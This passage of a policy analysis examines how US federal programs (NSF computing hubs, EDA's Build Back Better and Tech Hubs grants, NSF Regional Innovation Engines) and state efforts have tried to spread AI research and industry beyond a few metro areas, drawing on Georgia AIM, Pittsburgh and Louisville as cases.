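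NSF will pay for technical staff, training, course materials and coordination, but not for computers, data, software, storage or cloud services. Each consortium has to raise the money for these itself and show that it has the resources or is acquiring them. The equipment must remain available for the full five years.

This reverses the task force's plan, in which most of the federal money went to machines, but there is a case for it. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* warns that many middle- and lower-tier research universities lack people with the technical skills to use more compute. The hubs would pay for such people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in NSF's announcement that regional partners could pool enough money to build at a scale "no federal program" could reach alone.

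If ten hubs each matched Florida's $70 million, they would have to raise $700 million in total, slightly less than the task force wanted the federal government to invest every two years. An average hub could get at most about $10 million from NSF, or $2 million a year. That would pay for a small technical staff, but it is a weak incentive for a state that has to raise several times as much for the computers.

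Regions that already have computing equipment start with an advantage, because NSF accepts equipment a consortium already has. States with budget surpluses, large foundations or big technology employers also have an advantage. NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Dell have said they intend to support participants, which might give some regions the kind of help Florida got through Malachowsky. But companies choose their own partners, and may prefer large universities that will buy more equipment later.

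NSF offers some protection to smaller places. Neighboring states can apply together, planning grants are available, and no region, including California, can win more than one award. Applicants must also explain how small colleges and community colleges will get access. But NSF expects to give larger awards to hubs that serve more people and have more computing resources. A rich, populous region can therefore raise more money for machines and receive more from NSF to staff them. *Building AI Cities* recommended that federal help go first to places the market had passed over, and many of those will struggle to meet the entry requirement.

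### Why a data center nearby is not enough

A commercial data center may bring a region construction work and tax revenue, but it doesn't give local researchers easier access to computing power. Its owners and paying customers use the computers, usually over a network from somewhere else, and a nearby professor would need the same contract and budget as any distant customer.

Being near a public supercomputer doesn't guarantee access either. To use Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, through the pilot, researchers needed a project big enough to use at least 20% of the system. Small colleges nearby got no special access. A shared national pool is workable because networks let a researcher in Wyoming use a computer in Texas. Local access depends on the terms of use, so a state that offers a data center tax breaks would do better to ask in return for a fixed share of computing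 time for its universities and money for staff to help people use it.

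## Grants to build AI industries in new regions

Research money and computing power do little for a region whose graduates have to move away to find work. Muro and colleagues counted about a dozen metro areas with the beginnings of an AI industry and thought too few would grow large enough to sustain one. They thought better research, computing and training would not be enough to change this. They wanted Congress to support whole regional industries through challenge grants, which are large awards that coalitions of universities, companies and governments compete for by submitting joint plans.

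The plan is joint because its parts depend on one another. Technical colleges have little reason to teach AI skills that local manufacturers don't need, and manufacturers have little reason to buy AI systems if nobody nearby can run them. One award can pay for the courses, the test equipment and the advice to businesses at the same time.

The report's model was the Build Back Better Regional Challenge, which the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a Commerce Department agency, ran with pandemic relief money. EDA first gave planning grants to 60 applicants, including $500,000 to Georgia Tech (Georgia Tech, 2022). In September 2022 it chose 21 coalitions to share $1 billion. The winners brought over $300 million in local matching commitments, according to EDA's *Build Back Better Technical Fact Sheet* (2022). Few of them worked on AI. Five, for example, were biotechnology and health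 clusters, and four made vehicles or aircraft.

EDA suggested an "AI corridor" as a possible project in its call for proposals, and Muro and colleagues identify two finalists, Georgia and Louisville, as AI initiatives. Georgia won about $65 million, and Louisville lost.

### AI for Georgia's factories

Georgia Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing (Georgia AIM) is the 2023 report's main example of what a challenge grant can do. Georgia Tech's research corporation leads the coalition, whose partners include the state's technical colleges, Spelman College and a center for Black entrepreneurs in Atlanta. The coalition wants to bring AI into the state's existing industries, such as food production, batteries and defense, in ways that help workers instead of replacing them.

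The largest of its nine projects is a pilot facility where companies and researchers can test AI on industrial machines. Georgia Tech had opened the building in 2017 because laboratory research can show that a new technique works, but often can't show manufacturers whether it will break down or become too expensive at full scale. Government Technology's *Georgia Tech Launches Testbed for AI-Driven Manufacturing* describes a further difficulty with AI. Factory owners want proof that new software works before they connect it to their equipment and confidential data, but the startups that write the software cannot afford the equipment needed to test it.

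Companies can join a consortium that gives them time in the facility each year, or make their own agreements with Georgia Tech. One participating company has developed software that links data from different machines without moving or reformatting it. Earlier collaborations required every partner to agree on one data platform, which some would not do.

According to Georgia Tech's *AI and Automation Converge*, Georgia AIM contributed over $23 million to the expansion for equipment, staff and training programs, and the university contributed another $16 million for construction. The building tripled in size to 60,000 square feet and reopened in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the award. Most of the results Georgia AIM has reported so far therefore came before its main project was ready.

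The training takes place mostly at technical colleges. The Technical College System of Georgia set two targets for the end of the grant, 93,000 credit hours at five colleges and jobs in a related field for 97% of graduates. Georgia Tech describes one rural college that started two manufacturing programs after Georgia AIM helped it obtain precision-machining equipment. The skills these programs teach are useful in many factories but only loosely related to AI.

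Route Fifty's *Unless states act soon, the ‘AI rich’ will ‘only get richer’* reported in 2023 that Georgia AIM also hoped, within five years, to raise women's share of the state's manufacturing jobs from 18% to 23% and Black workers' share from 6% to 15%. The 6% looks low for a state where about a third of residents are Black, so it may cover only certain kinds of job. Either way, a $65 million project is unlikely to change the makeup of a whole state's manufacturing workforce that quickly.

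By September 2024 the pilot facility had hosted 224 events involving more than 268 businesses, and the coalition had set up three incubators and four AI manufacturing studios at technical colleges, according to EDA's *Georgia Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing*. In March 2026 Georgia Tech also reported 21 journal articles, two full patent applications and programs that had reached thousands of students. Neither list includes the number of factories that installed AI because of the project or the number of people it helped into jobs, which are the results that matter most for Georgia's economy.

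Private companies have contributed little to Georgia AIM. In its first two years they gave $4 million in cash, about six cents for each federal dollar, and $8 million in goods and services. Public bodies and nonprofits gave $100 million, nearly two-thirds of it in goods and services. Companies might pay more now that the pilot facility is open, and their contributions would be a fair measure of how useful they find it.

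Even if Georgia AIM succeeds, it will mostly turn Georgia's manufacturers into users of AI. That could be worth a great deal to them, but it is not the same as building an AI industry in Atlanta. The project spends much of its money on the use of AI. If AI follows the pattern that Kalyani and colleagues found, its use was more likely than the industry to spread without a grant, although small rural factories might have waited a long time for it.

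### Pittsburgh won and Louisville lost

Pittsburgh's coalition won $62.7 million for 11 counties in southwestern Pennsylvania. Muro and colleagues call it one of two AI-related winners, but the plan was as much about robotics as AI. Its Expanded Pathways to New Economy Careers project aimed to extend existing AI and robotics training from the city and its leading universities to rural areas and former coal towns. The project spreads the benefits within a region that already had strong AI research but does not create a new center.

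Louisville had less to build on in AI, which made it a better test of whether a grant could start something new. The Louisville Healthcare CEO Council wanted to make the region a national center for digital health care by training more AI workers and helping health care companies adopt the technology. Like Georgia's plan, Louisville's relied on an existing industry.

Louisville is the obvious case for checking the report's claim that even a losing bid can be worthwhile, but Muro and colleagues describe only what its coalition had proposed. Writing ten months after the decision, they name no course, company or local donor that had carried part of the plan forward. Louisville's interest in AI also predated the bid. Brookings had published a study in 2021 on how the city could attract AI and data jobs, so some of the agreement behind the bid may have existed without the contest.

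The claim is still plausible, though the evidence from Louisville does not yet support or refute it. A coalition that has agreed on priorities can apply for funding elsewhere, and the planning grant covers some of the cost of reaching that agreement. But preparing a bid takes months of work from people who could be doing something else, and a region that loses has to find the money for its plan on its own.

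### Tech Hubs, with 8% of the money

*Building AI Cities* recommended that Congress fully fund two newer programs. Tech Hubs, run by EDA, supports regions that could become leaders in a technology important to national security. In 2022, Congress authorized $10 billion for the program over five years. By July 2026, Congress had appropriated just over $800 million, according to EDA's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)*.

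The full $10 billion would have provided an average of $500 million for each of the 20 hubs the law called for. EDA instead named 31 hubs in October 2023 and gave 12 of them a total of $504 million in July 2024, an average of $42 million each for up to five years. The other 19 received $500,000 each to develop their strategies. A grant of $42 million can pay for a training center and a laboratory, but it seems unlikely to pull an industry away from San Francisco or Boston.

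In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department chose six more hubs to receive over $200 million. The Trump administration rescinded those awards in May 2025 and announced a new competition. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the earlier process "rushed, opaque, and unfair," according to FedScoop's *Commerce selects six Tech Hubs winners for re-awarded funds*. The program's supporters objected that regions were losing money the government had promised them. The hubs that eventually won again still lost well over a year of work.

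On July 20, 2026, EDA announced plans to give $169 million to six of the 19 hubs still without major funding. Only two of the earlier six, in Maine and Missouri, were among them. Hubs based in Alabama, Oregon, Vermont and Washington State permanently lost their awards, and EDA left $51 million of the available $220 million unused.

Two hubs won in both rounds, about as many as would be expected if someone had twice drawn six names at random from the same 19. This suggests that the choice between hubs depends heavily on who is judging, which is a problem for regions that need to plan for a decade. It does not prove that the first round was unfair, because the new administration may have had different priorities.

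The 2026 round also somewhat supports the idea that losing can be useful, since all six hubs had lost in 2024. But what they gained was another federal grant, which they would not have received if Congress had stopped funding the program.

Muro told FedScoop that the new awards showed the president's commitment to "what is in fact a bipartisan project." Muro has a stake in Tech Hubs as co-author of a paper that helped inspire it, but the evidence supports the comment, because a Republican administration kept the program even though it canceled its predecessor's choices.

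### The Regional Innovation Engines

NSF's Regional Innovation Engines have had a steadier history. Each Engine is a coalition that tries to turn research into products and companies in its own region. NSF funded the first group in 2024 and now counts nine Engines in it. They received $135 million in their first two years, and NSF says they have attracted more than $2 billion in matching commitments from companies, donors and state and local governments. That is about $15 for every dollar from NSF, but the ratio is likely to shrink because some of the committed money may never be spent.

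Eight of the nine Engines are set to receive another $45 million each over three years, according to Brookings' *With new funding, NSF's Regional Innovation Engines are attempting to expand*. The full amount depends on future appropriations. In July 2026, NSF added 12 Engines in 20 states. Each starts with $15 million over two years and could receive up to $160 million over ten years if it meets its milestones.

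If all 12 earned the maximum, they would cost $1.92 billion over the decade, or an average of $192 million a year. That is nearly as much as the $200 million Congress set aside for the entire program in fiscal 2026. NSF will need more money or will have to drop some of the 12. Dropping the weakest would be reasonable, and it would leave more money for the regions most likely to build a real cluster.

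The selection of regions has followed the aims of *Building AI Cities* fairly closely. Brookings found that regions with a medium level of innovation and some economic need made up a larger share of the remaining applicants at each stage of the first competition. None of the 12 new Engines is in California. Money went to places like northeast Ohio and Rochester, which have research and industry to build on but have gained less from the technology boom.

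### Most of the winners only use AI

Few of these regions have AI as their main business. The table counts a region as using AI if the agency or Muro and colleagues mention AI when describing the region's plan.

| Awards | Regions | AI is the main field | AI is one tool or topic among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build Back Better, 2022 | 21 | 1 (Georgia) | 1 (Pittsburgh) |
| Tech Hubs, July 2026 | 6 | 0 | 1 (Virginia) |
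| Innovation Engines, July 2026 | 12 | 0 | 11 |

The Virginia hub will use "AI-enabled" manufacturing to make medicines, according to EDA's *U.S. Department of Commerce Intends to Invest $169 Million in Tech Hubs* (2026). The other five hubs work on quantum technology, critical minerals, forest products, nuclear energy and biomanufacturing. The Congressional Research Service's *Facts and Figures* lists quantum computing, biomanufacturing and critical minerals among the fields of the 12 hubs that won in 2024.

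Of the 12 new Engines, Oregon's comes closest to being an exception. It will use AI to design computer chips and control the machines that make them, and it aims to make chip design fully automatic. The product is still a chip, so the table lists AI as a tool, but the Engine could reasonably go in the other column.

NSF lists AI as a focus of every new Engine except Rochester's, which develops lasers. Even the New England seafood Engine has the AI label. Applicants have good reason to mention AI because it is a federal priority, and readers can't tell from the label how much of the work involves it. Muro and colleagues found AI themes in 88 of more than 600 early proposals to the program, under 15%, though they may have counted more strictly than NSF does now.

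AI is a substantial part of some of the plans. Indiana's Engine would combine records from the state's hospitals, universities and orthopedic companies into a very large data set on bones, joints and muscles, and use it to develop better implants and AI diagnosis. Indiana's implant makers could use the results directly, so the work is more likely to stay in the state than work based on a general collection of health records. Muro and colleagues hoped for this kind of invention.

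Full funding for both programs would probably have produced more projects like this one, but it might not have spread AI development itself. The law lets regions choose among many technologies, and most have chosen something they already do well. That is sensible for Maine or Alaska, but it makes these programs an indirect way to pursue the report's aim.

### Training workers

The 2023 report recommended making the Good Jobs Challenge, a job training competition, permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Development Administration* (August 2026) does not list the competition among EDA's main programs.

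Congress created a lasting legal basis for workforce training grants when it renewed EDA's authority in January 2025. EDA has used it for the AI Upskill Accelerator Pilot, which pays partnerships in particular industries to plan AI training, write courses and teach them. Like the Good Jobs Challenge, the pilot is meant to train people for identified employers, but it is an addition to an existing grant program and could end as easily as the challenge did. In 2026 NSF also invited proposals for state coordination hubs under the TechAccess program.

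### What the evaluations have found

EDA chose Purdue University, the University of Michigan, the Research Triangle Institute and Brookings to study the Build Back Better challenge. Gallardo, Wiltse and Sanders (2025) report Purdue's results in *Measuring Outcomes and Regional Transformation of the Build Back Better Regional Challenge*. They surveyed all 21 coalitions every quarter from early 2023 to mid-2025, using questions they designed with EDA.

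The coalitions reported 3,388 new jobs, 4,578 retained jobs and 548 new businesses. They had placed more than 6,600 people in jobs after training. The $1 billion works out to about $295,000 per new job, which is expensive, but many projects were unfinished and Georgia's pilot facility was ten months from opening. The coalitions dealt with more than 26,000 businesses, of which 437 had invested in or adopted new technology.

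Gallardo and colleagues credit the program with attracting $4.3 billion in other money, over two-thirds of it private. This is the largest figure and the least certain, because it includes money that companies or governments had only announced or set aside. Georgia's private share was about 11% in its first two years, so the overall figure is little help in predicting what an AI project can attract.

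The Purdue team looked for suspiciously large numbers, searched for public announcements and asked coalitions for evidence. This was worthwhile because GAO, Congress's auditor, found in a review of EDA's disaster recovery grants that the agency had suspended its own checks on the job figures recipients report. Such checks can catch false numbers but cannot show how many of the jobs would have existed without the grant.

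A stronger study would compare the 21 winners with the finalists that lost. If the winning regions had gained more jobs and companies by 2030 than losing regions with similar starting points, the grants would deserve some of the credit. The study could also record how much of each losing plan went ahead, to test what Muro and colleagues said about unsuccessful bids.

The Engines have no long-term results yet. Brookings Metro is following four of them for a year, with funding from NSF, which runs the program. Brookings discloses the funding, but Brookings Metro has also urged Congress to fund the Engines since 2023. Its researchers know the subject well and will probably produce a useful account of how the Engines operate, but someone without a stake in the program should judge whether the Engines work.

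### From federal clusters to state adoption

State and local governments have tried cheaper methods. San Diego's four studies measured how companies in life sciences, transportation, cybersecurity and other local industries were using AI, so that officials could design help for each industry. The AI TENNessee Initiative offers small grants to start research projects and bring teams together. Muro and colleagues give no results for either, but a study like San Diego's costs little and could keep a region from investing in an industry it barely has.

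Many places still lack a plan. Work Shift reported that Muro was "somewhat alarmed" by how unclear local strategies were. Mississippi was one of the better cases, with money for basic AI skills and a focus on manufacturing and defense. Boston had looked for gaps in who could get training and computing power. In a July 2026 guide for states, Brookings criticized them for spreading economic programs across too many agencies and relying too much on incentives for companies.

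In Senate testimony summarized in Brookings' *How the U.S. can maintain its edge in AI* (2026), Muro still asked for regional clusters and for federal challenge grants like the Engines. But he made them part of a national plan for AI adoption that also covered energy, data centers and income support for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The 2023 report included little about those other topics.

AI adoption is also a priority in the advice that Brookings published for new governors and legislators in November 2026. The audience partly explains the change, since a governor cannot appropriate federal research money. But the aim is also different. In 2023 Muro and colleagues wanted more regions to develop AI, whereas a state could follow all of the new advice and still buy all of its AI from companies in San Francisco.
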